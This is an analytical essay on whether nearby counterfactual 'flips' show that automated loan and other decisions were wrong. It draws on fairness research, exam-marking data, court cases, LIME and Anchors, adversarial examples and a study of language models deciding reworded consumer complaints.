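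Satisfying the condition can introduce errors, and the miniature problem makes their rate easy to calculate. Suppose everyone agrees that applicants 0.2 apart are completely different and that smaller gaps count in proportion. A lender could then satisfy the condition with a lottery in which the chance of approval rises steadily from 0 for people at 0.4 to 1 for people at 0.6. Nobody could complain that a near neighbour had been treated very differently, but the lottery would give 5 per cent of all applicants the epistemically incorrect decision, whereas the sharp threshold gave it to nobody. A flip that shows neighbours were treated inconsistently therefore need not show that anyone was judged incorrectly.

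Deciding where the measure should come from is harder. Dwork and colleagues say it should ideally reflect who is truly similar, but in practice will probably be society's best current approximation. They want it to be public and open to revision. They expect a regulator to impose it or a civil rights organisation to propose it, and do not rely on the decision maker to be fair. They concede that justifying access to such a measure is among the most challenging parts of their framework.

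Later work has not made choosing the measure much easier. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) says that the people who set the policy have to define the measure, that this is not simple, and that people who count as similar in one context may not in another. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) considers it sound to impose the measure from outside but points to an alternative that uses a human arbiter. Dwork and colleagues themselves suggest asking a panel of experts about selected pairs of people and extending their answers to everyone else.

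Experts may disagree about the distance measure for reasons that more data would not resolve. Dwork and colleagues discuss a view behind affirmative action, that recorded achievements can understate the potential of people who had fewer resources. On this view, a top candidate from a disadvantaged group is most similar to a top candidate from the general population, even if their test scores differ. Someone who rejects this view will compare the two by their scores and get a different set of near neighbours.

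In lending, the obvious measure is similarity in creditworthiness, and Dwork and colleagues mention credit scores as a measure already in use. But a lender cannot use its own model's estimates to defend the model. If an overgrown decision tree gives very different estimates for requests of 1,344 and 1,382, a measure based on those estimates would place the two applications far apart, and the flip would no longer seem to result from a small change. Using the true probabilities would avoid this circularity, but anyone who knew them could check the refusal directly and would not need a flip.

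### Real cases and differences that matter

Someone could instead set ε so that the neighbourhood holds a fixed number of real applicants, such as the fifty most similar people whose loans have ended. The lender can then count how many of them repaid and check the model's estimate against real outcomes. The check is rough, because if the true repayment rate is 80 per cent, the share among fifty people will typically be off by about six percentage points.

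The drawback is that the size of the neighbourhood then depends on who else has applied. Fifty people make up one in twenty of the records in the German Credit data. An applicant with an unusual history has few people like her, so her neighbourhood would have to include people who are not much like her. Any ε expressed in standard deviations also depends on the other applicants. The loan amounts in those data vary so much that a tenth of a standard deviation is about 280, roughly a fifth of the 1,344 that one applicant asked for.

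Verma and colleagues treat closeness to real data as a separate requirement from closeness to the applicant, because a small change can still produce a combination of features too unusual to trust. Records of real cases may therefore be more useful for ruling out flips that depend on such combinations than for setting ε.

Another approach is to consider whether a difference matters for the decision, legally or practically. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of two very similar loan applicants, one aged 17 and the other 18. A year is a small step on most statistical scales, but it justifies opposite decisions because the two differ in legal capacity. By contrast, the extra 38 in the credit example, spread over two years, would add less than 2 a month before interest, and a loan officer would struggle to explain why that should matter.

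Judging whether a difference is material means setting a separate tolerance for each feature, perhaps zero for legal age and a few per cent for the amount requested. These tolerances are easy to explain, and a lender could publish them in advance. But they depend on somebody's judgment of what matters, and a difference that looks trivial may still help to predict repayment.

### The record's own margin of error

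The best-grounded choice of ε is based on how accurate the record is. If a change no larger than the record's possible error would flip the decision, the lender cannot rule out that the applicant's true features would lead to approval, so the record is not enough to decide the application.

Wachter and colleagues use a related idea to defend Manhattan distance. They want counterfactuals to help people check their records for mistakes, and they suggest treating mistakes in different features as independent and as following a Laplace distribution. In this distribution, the probability of an error of size e falls in proportion to exp(−|e|/b), where b is the typical size of an error in that feature. For several features, the probabilities multiply, which gives

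exp(−(|e₁|/b₁ + |e₂|/b₂ + … + |eₖ|/bₖ)).

The sum in the inner brackets is a Manhattan distance, with each change measured in units of typical error. A smaller distance means a more likely combination of errors. The nearest set of changes that reverses the refusal is therefore the most likely set of recording mistakes that could have turned an approval into a refusal.

But Wachter and colleagues divide by how much a feature varies among people, which can be very different from how inaccurately it is recorded. Salaries differ by tens of thousands of pounds, yet an employer's payroll may be exact to the penny. Freiesleben and colleagues note that estimates of salary or monthly expenses can vary substantially for people who are self-employed or work on commission. Measuring distance in units of typical error answers all three questions. Features that nobody could have got wrong drop out of the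 search, the size of the error sets the scale, and ε becomes the number of typical errors that one is willing to take seriously.

The flip at 1,382 is only a small fraction of a standard deviation away, but on this measure it is not near, because it lies outside the record's margin of error. The record shows the amount the applicant requested, so if she meant to ask for 1,344, it contains no error.

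A self-employed borrower may be in a better position. Suppose her recorded income is £30,000, the standard error of that figure is £2,000, and the model would approve her from £31,000. If errors follow a bell curve and nothing else is known about her income, there is about a 31 per cent chance that her true income is high enough. The refusal is still more likely than not to match her true income, so the counterfactual cannot justify reversing it, but it does give a definite reason to check her tax return.

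The lender can reply that its model learned from earlier records with the same kind of errors, so its estimate for a recorded income of £30,000 already averages over people who really earn more and people who really earn less. The refusal may therefore be justified by the evidence in the record. This is a fair defence of the refusal, but not of leaving the record unchecked when an easy check could change the answer.

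### Exam marks near a grade boundary

Exam marking is a well-measured case of this kind. England's exam boards mix answers that senior examiners have already marked into the piles of ordinary examiners, who do not know which ones they are. *Marking consistency metrics*, a 2018 report by Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira published by the exams regulator Ofqual, uses 16.4 million marking events, nearly all of them from such answers, to calculate how often a student would receive the grade that follows from the senior examiners' "definitive" marks.

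The probability is highest at the extremes of the mark range and dips near each grade boundary. In one mathematics qualification it was 100 per cent except within a few marks of a boundary. The average over a whole qualification ranged from 96 per cent for one in mathematics to 52 per cent for one in English language and literature. Mathematics questions usually have an objectively correct answer, while two examiners can reasonably disagree about an essay. A gap of a few marks can therefore be decisive in one subject and mean very little in another, so using a single ε for all subjects would be a mistake.

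In the physics qualifications, the standard deviation of the differences between examiners' marks and definitive marks was typically within 2 per cent of the maximum mark, or 4 marks in an exam with 200 marks. If the standard deviation is 4 marks and there is no general tendency to mark harshly or leniently, a student 1 mark below a boundary has about a 40 per cent chance that the definitive mark would reach it. The chance is 16 per cent for a student 4 marks below and about 0.1 per cent for one 12 marks below. Nearness is therefore worth measuring in units of error, but somebody still has to decide whether a 16 per cent chance justifies a second look.

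Critics drew a harsher conclusion from the same research, as in HEPI's *1 school exam grade in 4 is wrong. Does this matter?*, but "wrong" is too strong. Rhead and colleagues point out that some answers have more than one legitimate mark, that the exam boards' systems record only one, and that counting the others would raise the probabilities. Ofqual, in a reply to the MP Alex Mayer, says its research shows that marking is generally good. Even if it is, the grades of students near a boundary can remain unsettled.

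The education magazine Tes adds that inconsistency also gives some students a higher grade than they arguably should have received. These students have no reason to complain, and neither do borrowers approved by a narrow margin. A lender that rechecks only its refusals will correct errors in only one direction.

### A legal precedent for asking for more evidence

American courts must allow for measurement error when an IQ score close to a legal cutoff could decide whether a defendant is executed. The Constitution forbids executing people with an intellectual disability, which is usually defined partly by an IQ of about 70 or below. In *Hall v. Florida*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2014) rejected a strict cutoff at 70 and held that a defendant whose score falls within the test's margin of error must be able to present more evidence of disability, including testimony about how he copes with everyday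 life. In *Moore v. Texas*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2017) confirmed that courts must take account of this error when a score is slightly above 70.

In a later case, Joseph Smith, who was sentenced to death in Alabama, had taken five IQ tests and scored between 72 and 78. Allowing for standard error, the lowest score meant an IQ between 69 and 75. The trial court called it a close case and was not confident that it could dismiss the lowest score as an outlier, so it also considered school records, family testimony and expert opinion. It found on all the evidence that Smith was intellectually disabled. The appeals court upheld this finding but rejected any suggestion that the 69 alone could settle the matter. Justice Sotomayor recounts this history in a concurring opinion in *Hamm v. Smith* (2026), in which the U.S. Supreme Court dismissed Alabama's appeal without ruling on how courts should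 weigh several scores together.

Averaging four independent, equally accurate measurements halves the standard error because their errors partly cancel out. A lender that has confirmed an income from several independent sources can therefore justify a smaller ε than one with a single estimate. But averaging does not reduce an error that all the sources share.

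## Does a nearby flip show that the decision was wrong?

A nearby flip does not by itself show that the decision was wrong. Suppose a refused applicant and her lender agree on how to measure distance, and both accept that a changed application, which the lender would have approved, is near hers. She might argue that the two applications are practically the same and deserve the same decision, so the lender was wrong to refuse her. But some nearby applications deserve different decisions, and even if these two deserve the same one, the mistake could be approving the changed application.

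### If both applications deserve the same decision

Her premise, which Freiesleben and colleagues call the continuity rule, is that two people whose recorded features are very similar should receive the same decision. The rule applies to the decisions the evidence warrants, which can differ from those the model makes. If d stands for the epistemically correct decision, x for her application and x′ for the changed one, the rule requires d(x) = d(x′).

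They also define a weak kind of error. A decision is somewhere contestable if the model decides at least one input in the ε-neighbourhood incorrectly, whether or not that input is the person's own. They prove that the decision about a person is somewhere contestable if the continuity rule holds for her and her counterfactual and the distance between them is less than ε.

To prove this, let d̂ be the model's decision, with 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. The model refuses her application and approves the changed one, so d̂(x) = 0 and d̂(x′) = 1. If her refusal was incorrect, there is an error at x, which is in its own neighbourhood. If her refusal was correct, then d(x) = 0, and by the continuity rule d(x′) = 0 too. But the model approves x′, so there is an error at x′, which is less than ε from x. In both cases, the neighbourhood contains an error.

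The two applications deserve the same decision and the model treats them differently, so exactly one of its two decisions is wrong. This reasoning doesn't show which one. If the approval is wrong, the lender could correct its model by refusing the changed application as well, which would not help the applicant.

The proof also assumes that her record is accurate. If the record contains a mistake, the proof shows only what decision the recorded figures would warrant, and she may deserve a different one.

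Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that a nearby error can be a starting point for challenging a decision but is not enough to overturn it. They call such an error a very weak signal, because most predictive models make errors somewhere.

### Three refusals by one faulty model

Freiesleben and colleagues demonstrate the gap with a one-feature problem in which an applicant repays if the feature x plus a random number between 0 and 1 is at least 1, so the true probability of repaying equals x. The threshold τ is 0.5, and ε is 0.1. The faulty model estimates this probability as 2x when x is below 0.5 and 2 − 2x otherwise, so its estimate rises to 1 at x = 0.5 and falls back to 0 at x = 1. It therefore approves applicants with x between 0.25 and 0.75 and refuses everyone else, including those most likely to repay.

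The counterexample is a refused applicant at 0.2 whose decision flips at 0.25. The estimate exactly equals the threshold at 0.25, so 0.26 is a safer value for the flip. The example also includes two other refused applicants.

| Applicant's x | Model's estimate | Flip within 0.1 | Estimate at the flip | Correct decision | The refusal was |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.52 | refuse | correct |
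| 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.52 | approve | wrong |
| 0.95 | 0.10 | none | – | approve | wrong |

The model gives the applicants at 0.20 and 0.80 the same estimate. Their flips, at 0.26 and 0.74, are equally far away and have the same estimate as each other. The continuity rule holds for both pairs, since 0.20 and 0.26 both deserve refusal and 0.74 and 0.80 both deserve approval. Yet the lender was right to refuse the applicant at 0.20 and wrong to refuse the one at 0.80. If each applicant saw only the distance to the flip and the model's estimates, they would have identical evidence.

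The applicant at 0.95 has the strongest claim of the three, but no nearby flip supports it, because she would have to move about 0.2 before the model approved her. In this problem, a nearby counterfactual cannot reveal the worst mistakes, because the model also misjudges everyone close to the misjudged applicant. Failing to find a nearby flip therefore doesn't prove that a refusal was right.

For this model, a nearby flip is no evidence that a refusal was wrong. Out of 1,000 applicants, the model refuses about 500, half of them wrongly. About 200 of the 500 have a flip within 0.1, and half of those 200 were wrongly refused, the same share as among the 300 without one. No lender would knowingly use a model this bad, but the example shows that a nearby flip, even together with a sound continuity rule, does not imply that the decision about that person was wrong.

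### When neighbours deserve different decisions

The continuity rule does not hold for every pair. Freiesleben and colleagues themselves give the exception of two borrowers aged 17 and 18, who differ in legal capacity. A lender is right to refuse the younger and approve the older, and would be wrong about both if it did the reverse. In general, when two applications deserve different decisions and receive different decisions, the lender has made either no mistakes or two.

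Such cases also arise without legal cutoffs. Any standard that approves some people and refuses others has to separate some who are nearly alike, as in the line of closely spaced applicants.

Most pairs can still satisfy the continuity rule. Applicants at 0.20, 0.25, 0.30 and so on up to 0.80 form twelve pairs of neighbours, and with a threshold of 0.5, only the pair at 0.50 and 0.55 deserves opposite decisions. An applicant can therefore drop the claim that all near neighbours deserve the same decision and argue only that she and her counterfactual do.

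She may have good grounds for this. Suppose the change to her application would shift her true probability of repayment by at most 0.2 percentage points. The correct decision can then differ only if her probability is within 0.2 points of the threshold, which is unlikely for an applicant picked at random.

But a counterfactual search returns only pairs that the model decides differently, and the better the model is, the more of these pairs have one member on each side of the true threshold. For the flawless lender who approves exactly the people above 0.5, the continuity rule holds for about 94 per cent of all pairs 0.06 apart but fails for every pair that the search returns. An applicant who relies on the rule's general success rate is therefore assuming that the lender's model is faulty near her, which is what she set out to show.

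Researchers studying individual fairness have run into the same problem. *Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* (2023) considers designing the score so that nobody lands near a threshold, but the score would then have to jump, giving similar people very different scores. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) studies people who can spend money or effort to change their features. It proves that, under certain conditions, a fixed threshold cannot satisfy individual fairness, and it identifies conditions under which a randomized threshold does.

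A lender that does not want to use a lottery can at best treat most neighbours alike. *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (2022) describes how to replace a fair lottery with a fixed rule drawn from a family of such rules. Most rules in the family give the same decision to both people in most pairs of neighbours. A few pairs still receive opposite decisions, and a person in one of them could complain about the flip even though the lender had done nearly all that consistency can require.

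### Treating like cases alike

The continuity rule owes much of its appeal to the older principle that like cases should be treated alike. *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike* traces that principle's influence from Aristotle to modern thinking about equality and legal precedent. The legal scholar Westen, its best-known critic, argued in 1982 that the principle is empty. According to Westen, applying it requires an outside standard for deciding which people are alike, and the principle is then superfluous because that standard already determines how to treat each person. Cohen, in *Is Equal Protection Like Oakland?*, describes the problem in American constitutional law, where the idea of equality does not itself determine whether two people are "similarly situated".

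Defenders reply that this shows only that the principle is insufficient by itself. People can still learn from it that unequal treatment matters and needs a reason.

The first half of the criticism fits counterfactual explanations well. An applicant who knows that the lender would have approved a slightly different application still needs a standard for which differences matter before concluding that the lender treated like cases differently. The model does not supply that standard.

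The second half is less convincing here. A loan officer may be confident that a trivial difference in the amount requested cannot justify opposite decisions, without knowing whether both applications should be approved or both refused. The officer can then learn from the principle that one of the two decisions is wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues' theorem also establishes only this.

Consistency alone does not establish which decision the applicant should have received. Dwork and colleagues, whose fairness condition requires similar people to be treated similarly, note that a decision maker can always satisfy it by giving everyone the same chances, so a lender that refused everybody would comply. They also note that a single similarity measure is compatible with many different policies. Using the same measure of creditworthiness, one advertiser may want to reach people with good credit and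 another people with poor credit. Both can meet the condition while making opposite decisions about the same person.

The applicant might instead appeal to precedent. *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike* observes that a system of precedent deliberately treats some unlike cases as alike to serve other goals. A lender could have similar reasons to follow its earlier decisions, such as being predictable. But most counterfactual explanations describe an application that nobody submitted, so there is no earlier decision to follow. The applicant has a better claim to equal treatment if she can point to a real borrower whom the lender approved, though the lender may still answer that the approval was a mistake.

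### How likely the refusal is to be the error

A flip can be evidence that a refusal was wrong even if it is too weak to prove it. Huang and Grote write that a counterfactual exposes the local pattern behind a decision. If that pattern is flawed, they write, this alone is evidence that the person may be among the few whom a generally accurate model gets wrong.

A simple calculation shows when they are right. It is only an illustration, with invented error rates. Let a be the chance that the refusal is wrong and b the chance that approving the changed application is wrong, both judged before anyone compares the two. Assume that the errors are independent of each other and that the continuity rule holds for this pair, so that exactly one of the decisions is wrong. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that the refusal is the wrong one is

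a(1 − b) / [a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)].

The numerator is the chance that the refusal is wrong and the approval right. The denominator is that chance plus the chance that the refusal is right and the approval wrong. Suppose the lender is wrong about one in ten refused applicants like her, so a is 10 per cent.

| Chance that the approval is wrong (b) | Chance that the refusal is wrong, given the flip |
|---|---|
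| 2% | 84% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 80% | 3% |

When the two error rates are equal, the chance that the refusal was wrong rises to 50 per cent, whatever the rates are. An increase from 10 to 50 per cent would surely meet the standard for triggering a review, but hardly the stricter standard for a reversal.

However, if the approval is as likely to be wrong as right, the flip isn't evidence either way, and the chance that the lender was wrong to refuse the applicant stays at 10 per cent. If the approval is probably wrong, the flip is evidence that the refusal was right.

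The assumption of independence is not realistic, since a model that gets one application wrong will often get very similar ones wrong. This makes no difference if the two decisions have equal error rates, because each is still equally likely to be the only wrong one, but it matters if the rates are unequal. Suppose the refusal has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, the approval has a 50 per cent chance, and both are wrong 8 per cent of the time instead of the 5 per cent that independence implies. The refusal is then the only error 2 per cent of the time and the approval 42 per cent of the time, so the flip reduces the chance that the refusal was wrong to about 5 per cent.

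Whether a nearby flip shows that the decision was wrong therefore depends largely on how often the approvals found by a search are themselves wrong. That rate may well be high, because a search looks for any approval near the applicant, so if the model has mistakenly approved some small group nearby, the search will find it.

An invented lender in the one-feature problem illustrates the effect. Its model decides correctly for everyone except two small groups. It wrongly approves applicants with values between 0.30 and 0.32 and wrongly refuses those between 0.80 and 0.82. With 1,000 applicants spread evenly from 0 to 1, it refuses 500, and 20 of those refusals (4 per cent) are wrong.

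All 20 wrongly refused applicants have a flip within 0.1, but so do the 200 correctly refused applicants who are within 0.1 of the group approved by mistake, and another 80 just below the true threshold. Only 20 of the 300 refused applicants with a flip, about 7 per cent, were therefore wrongly refused. Leaving out the 80, for whom the continuity rule fails, raises the share to 9 per cent. A flip this close roughly doubles the chance that an applicant was wrongly refused, but the refusal is still very probably right.

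If each applicant had instead compared herself with one neighbour chosen at random from within 0.1, about 36 refused applicants would have found a flip for which the continuity rule holds, and half of them would have been wrongly refused. The result differs only because the neighbour is chosen differently, since the model is the same. An approved neighbour is therefore better evidence if it was chosen in advance than if it was the best result of a search through thousands of possibilities.

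The calculation also shows where an applicant should direct her effort. If she can establish that approving the changed application would be right, perhaps with records of similar borrowers who repaid, b falls to 2 per cent and the chance that her refusal was wrong rises to 84 per cent. But most of the evidence against the refusal then comes from those records rather than from the flip. Since the two applications deserve the same decision, evidence that one deserves approval is evidence that the other does too, and this would be true even if the model had refused both.

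### The applicant who asked for 1,344

In the real-data example, unlike in the one-feature problem, the applicant's flip at 1,382 goes in the wrong direction, because it makes the loan larger. Freiesleben and colleagues note that it therefore conflicts with a second intuition as well as continuity.

This gives her an argument that does not depend on how close the two requests are. Suppose that asking for more, with everything else unchanged, never makes repayment more likely. Then if a request for 1,382 deserves approval, so does a request for 1,344. If both deserve approval, refusing her was wrong. If neither does, approving the larger request is wrong. If only the smaller one does, the model is wrong about both. The model makes at least one error in every case, although refusing her may still have been correct. The lender cannot answer that a line has to fall somewhere, because a sensible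 line would not approve the larger request and refuse the smaller one.

Freiesleben and colleagues do not report whether the data list this applicant as a good or a bad credit risk. A copy of the data on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data sets, includes a record labeled "bad" with a requested amount of 1,344. That record may be hers, but other applicants could have requested the same amount.

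The researchers trained the tree on 800 of the 1,000 records and kept 200 for testing. A tree that can grow without limit keeps splitting its training records until almost every group contains only good or only bad risks, so it nearly always reproduces their labels. If the applicant's record was among the 800, her label was almost certainly "bad", and the refusal was normatively correct. If it was among the 200, the refusal is much weaker evidence of her label. Freiesleben and colleagues do not specify which group she was in.

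The tree did poorly on the test group. It classified 68 per cent of applicants correctly, whereas approving everyone would have been correct for 70 per cent, the share of good risks. It also refused 26.4 per cent of the good risks. These figures imply that it refused 70 of the 200 test applicants and that 37 of those 70 were good risks. If the applicant was in the test group, this record is a better reason to doubt her refusal than the flip is.

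Whether so many mistaken refusals are acceptable depends on how costly they are compared with mistaken approvals. According to the data's original documentation at the UCI Machine Learning Repository, approving a bad risk is five times as costly as refusing a good one. On that scale, the tree's mistakes on the test group add up to 172, compared with 300 for approving everyone and 140 for refusing everyone. The tree is therefore better than its accuracy suggests, but the lender would have done better to refuse everyone.

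The costs also affect which of the two decisions about the applicant was wrong, even though the flip is the same. Suppose the true probability of repayment is 0.7 for both 1,344 and 1,382. With a threshold of 0.5, both requests should be approved, so the error was refusing her. With the five-to-one costs, the threshold is 5/6, or about 0.83, so both should be refused and the error was approving the larger request.

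Even the closeness of this flip is uncertain. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected version of the data, the published amounts were changed by a monotonic (order-preserving) transformation whose exact form is unknown. The figures 1,344 and 1,382 are therefore not the sums that applicants requested. This hardly affects a decision tree, because its splits depend only on whether an amount is above or below some value. But the distance of 0.0137 standard deviations is between transformed amounts, and the real difference may have been relatively larger or smaller. The search also covered only amounts that occur in the data, so the decision may change slightly below 1,382.

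The applicant's flip was the closest of all, so a lender should not infer from her case that most refused applicants have one as close.

### LIME and Anchors

Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar results for two other widely used kinds of explanation. One of them, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations), varies a person's features slightly, records the model's estimates and fits a linear formula to them. The weight on each feature indicates whether it pushes the estimate up or down for people similar to this one. Someone can compare these weights with a monotonicity rule, such as the expectation that a higher income makes repayment more likely.

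If a feature's weight has the wrong sign and the formula fits the model closely enough, then the model's estimate is wrong for at least some nearby inputs. In the theorem, the fit is close enough if the formula's average squared error is smaller than the variance of that feature's term. For example, if the true probability never falls as income rises, and the model's estimates are all accurate, then a formula that falls with income must have an average squared error at least as large as the variance of its income term. The error can be smaller only if some of the estimates are inaccurate.

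This result is weaker than the one for counterfactuals because an inaccurate estimate need not lead to a wrong decision. In the one-feature problem, the faulty model estimates 0.8 for an applicant at 0.6, and its estimate falls as x increases although the true probability rises. At 0.55, the model estimates 0.9 when the true probability is 0.55. LIME would detect the falling estimate perfectly. But everyone within 0.1 of the applicant at 0.6 deserves approval and receives it, so none of these errors affects a decision.

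For the applicant who asked for 1,344, LIME gave the requested amount a positive weight of 0.0614, which agrees with the flip. Freiesleben and colleagues do not report how closely LIME's formula fitted the tree, so for her the flip is the firmer evidence of a conflict. Monotonicity rules can also be false. Freiesleben and colleagues point out that exceptionally high incomes may go with irregular cash flow, which can legitimately lower the estimated chance of repayment.

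An anchor is a set of conditions under which the model almost always makes the same decision for inputs near the person's. Freiesleben and colleagues compare anchors with reason rules, which name conditions that are sufficient for a decision. Suppose a sound reason rule requires approval wherever its conditions hold, but the model refuses nearly everyone nearby who meets an anchor's conditions. If enough nearby inputs meet both sets of conditions, the model must be refusing some that it should approve. The number needed depends on how many exceptions the anchor has. If the model approves 5 per cent of the nearby inputs that meet the anchor's conditions, more than 5 per cent of those inputs must also meet the reason rule's conditions.

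They illustrate this with a second tree, limited to three questions in a row, which classified 73 per cent of the test applicants correctly. It refused everyone in certain checking-account categories whose loan ran for more than 31.5 months, which covered 83 training applicants. The researchers supplied the reason rule themselves: people with loans of more than 31 months and savings in certain categories should be approved. Ten training applicants satisfied both sets of conditions. Here the researchers do give the true label of the applicant whose refusal they explain. She was a good risk, so the refusal was normatively incorrect, but the label establishes this, and a lender would not have had the label when it decided.

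The argument that anchors cannot show a person's own decision to be wrong has a flaw. The theorem is about someone who meets the conditions of the reason rule. In the counterexample, the rule requires refusal for everyone below 0.5, the model approves everyone between 0.25 and 0.75, and the applicant is at 0.55. The lender is right to approve this applicant, but the reason rule does not apply to them. If it did apply and were sound, approval would be wrong. The counterexample therefore covers only people who are near the range where the rule and the model conflict, but outside it.

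This correction is of limited help to a refused applicant. If she meets a condition that really is sufficient for approval, the decision to refuse her was epistemically incorrect. But she can show this with the rule and her own application, without the anchor.

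## What a nearby flip shows about the model

A nearby flip may be good evidence about the model even when it is poor evidence that a particular refusal was wrong. The model might be so fragile that a trivial edit to almost any application would reverse its decision. Or the training data might equally support another model, just as accurate, that would have approved this applicant. She is likely to call the refusal arbitrary in either case, but it could still be correct.

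### Adversarial examples

Researchers searched for nearby flips to attack models before anyone offered such flips as explanations. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a model misclassifies it. In one well-known attack, an image classifier classified a 3D-printed turtle as a rifle. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) describes an applicant who gets her loan by claiming two more pets than she has.

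Wachter and colleagues search for counterfactuals in essentially the same way that attackers search for adversarial examples, and they describe an adversarial example as "a counterfactual by a different name".

Freiesleben argues that counterfactuals differ from adversarial examples because only an adversarial example has to be misclassified. If a classifier labels every image correctly, it has no adversarial examples, but a search can still find counterfactuals, such as a 9 that looks very like a given 3.

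A smaller difference between counterfactuals and adversarial attacks is how much closeness matters. An attack still works if the altered input is slightly further away than necessary, but a counterfactual that is not the closest can mislead. If it changes an applicant's gender as well as her income when changing the income alone would have been enough, she may wrongly conclude that gender mattered.

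For a refused applicant, a flip to approval is an adversarial example only if approving the changed application would be a mistake. In that case, if her original application deserves the same decision as the changed one, the refusal was correct. A lender that says its model is easy to fool is therefore admitting a fault in it, but may also be defending the refusal.

### How similar the two searches are

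Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, worked out when the two kinds of search return the same input. Their proofs treat the model as linear near the person, with a score f(x) = w·x + b, where w lists the weights. The change that Wachter and colleagues' method makes to reach a target score s then simplifies to

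(s − f(x))·w / (μ + ‖w‖²),

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights and μ is the importance of staying close. An attack called DeepFool makes the same change with μ at zero and the decision boundary as its target. For example, with weights of 3 and 4 and a score of −5, DeepFool adds 0.6 to one feature and 0.8 to the other, which brings the score to exactly 0. The counterfactual search with μ at 1 adds 0.58 and 0.77 and stops just short. As μ shrinks, the difference disappears.

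Pawelczyk and colleagues prove upper limits on how far apart the results can be when the settings do not match. For one widely used attack, the limit is tighter when a person's score is close to the target, so the two searches are most alike for people near the boundary. They tested their limits on census records of 48,842 adults, records of 10,000 American defendants and the 1,000 German Credit applications, using logistic regressions and neural networks, and found no violations.

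They also compared which features each method changed most. The rankings had correlations of 0.90 to 1.00 when both methods followed the slope of the model's output or both stayed close to real data, but as low as 0.63 when there was one method of each type. These results show that the search cannot distinguish adversarial examples from other counterfactuals, but not that these counterfactuals were adversarial examples in Freiesleben's sense, because the results do not depend on whether the changed applications deserved approval.

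Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, ask why the same calculation seems to explain a loan decision but is baffling when applied to a photograph. Wachter and colleagues had suggested that attacks on images use unsuitable distance measures, which spread tiny changes over many pixels, and that the altered images are not realistic possibilities. Browne and Swift reply that changing a single pixel is often enough to fool a classifier, and that some altered images still fool it after being printed and photographed. They argue that the loan case differs because income means something to the applicant, unlike the redness of one pixel. A counterfactual that names race as the deciding factor in a hiring decision is a real explanation, though it may explain only why people should disregard the decision.

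This explains well why some flips are easier to understand than others. But a flip can involve a meaningful feature and still be unreasonable. The applicant who asked for 1,344 was refused, but would have succeeded by asking for more.

### Many small changes at once

When a model uses many features, small changes to all of them can add up to a large change in its score. If k independent features have equal influence, changing each by a tenth of a standard deviation in the applicant's favor raises her score by 0.1·√k standard deviations of the scores.

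| Number of features | Rise in score, in standard deviations | Refused applicants whose decision flips | Highest chance that a refusal with a flip is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 8% | 34% |
| 20 | 0.45 | 35% | 11% |
| 100 | 1.0 | 68% | 6% |
| 784 | 2.8 | 99.5% | 4% |

The last column assumes that 4 per cent of refusals are wrong, that every wrongly refused applicant has a flip, and that correctly refused applicants have one as often as the previous column shows. With 784 features, the number of pixels in a small image of a handwritten digit, nearly every refused applicant has a flip, so the chance that a refusal is wrong stays at about 4 per cent after one is found.

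The changes are small. However many features there are, the altered application is only about 7 per cent as far from the original as two randomly chosen applicants typically are from each other. But flips are easier to find in this calculation than they would be in most lending, because real features are correlated. If a higher income usually comes with larger savings and a longer job history, applicants' scores spread out more and the same small changes matter less. A search that may change only one or two features also finds fewer flips.

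Freiesleben gives another reason why nearby flips in images are usually misclassified. Training images cover a tiny part of the space of possible images, and those of different classes are far apart. An input close to one image but with a different label is therefore probably in a region the model has learned little about. This is less of a problem with tabular data, because models extrapolate better, the features depend on each other in simpler ways, and many searches for counterfactuals stay close to real cases.

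Researchers disagree about why adversarial examples exist. One explanation is that small effects add up, as in the table. Another, which Freiesleben also reports, is that models pick up patterns that predict the outcome but that people do not notice or use. If so, a flip that looks absurd to a loan officer might still reflect something true about borrowers.

### Language models and the wording of a complaint

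A language model can reverse its decision about a person even when the facts stay the same. Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, tested this with 1,000 complaints from American consumers about financial companies. Two language models were told to preserve every fact while rewriting each complaint in 36 styles, which varied the writer's apparent age, education, social class and location. Three systems then chose between no action, a non-monetary remedy and a payment. One of them, Jev, returns a probability for each option instead of text. Priest set Jev's threshold so that it awarded money as often as the system it was compared with.

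| System | Versions awarded money | Two versions of one complaint disagree about money | Complaints with any such disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.6% | 3.8% | 14.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 6.3% | 22.9% |
| Jev | 8.6% or 11.4% | 2.6–3.3% | 10.0–12.6% |

The 6.3 per cent disagreement rate is an average over all complaints, most of which never come close to earning a payment. On GPT-5-mini's figures, someone awarded money for one version would lose it about 28 per cent of the time with another version chosen at random, and someone denied money would gain it about 4 per cent of the time. Searching all 36 versions would find a flip much more often than trying one.

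The decisions were far from random. Random decisions at GPT-5-mini's rate of payment would have disagreed about 20 per cent of the time. Facts affected the decisions much more than style did. GPT-4o-mini's rate of payment was 91.5 percentage points higher when a complaint described a documented bank error and a loss than when it described the problem as the customer's fault.

The continuity rule is most convincing for rewording, because two complaints with the same facts plainly deserve the same decision. If they receive different decisions, one is wrong, though it may be the decision to pay. The rewriting was not perfect. Two other language models checked a sample, and one flagged a material change of fact in 3.3 per cent of the versions and the other in 11.7 per cent. But leaving out the flagged versions reduced GPT-4o-mini's disagreement rate in that sample only from 5.0 to 4.7 per cent.

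A model's decision can flip even when the wording stays the same. When Priest gave GPT-4o-mini identical texts again on a later day, it chose a different remedy for 2.8 per cent of them. Such a flip is at distance zero, so it falls inside every epsilon-neighbourhood, and it gives no information about the complainant.

GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini are small, older models, and these experiments did not involve real awards. Stability also varies between models. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) found that in a simulated loan-approval task, differences between applicants accounted for most of the explainable variation in decisions by Gemma-12B and Gemma-27B, while superficial differences in the prompt accounted for less.

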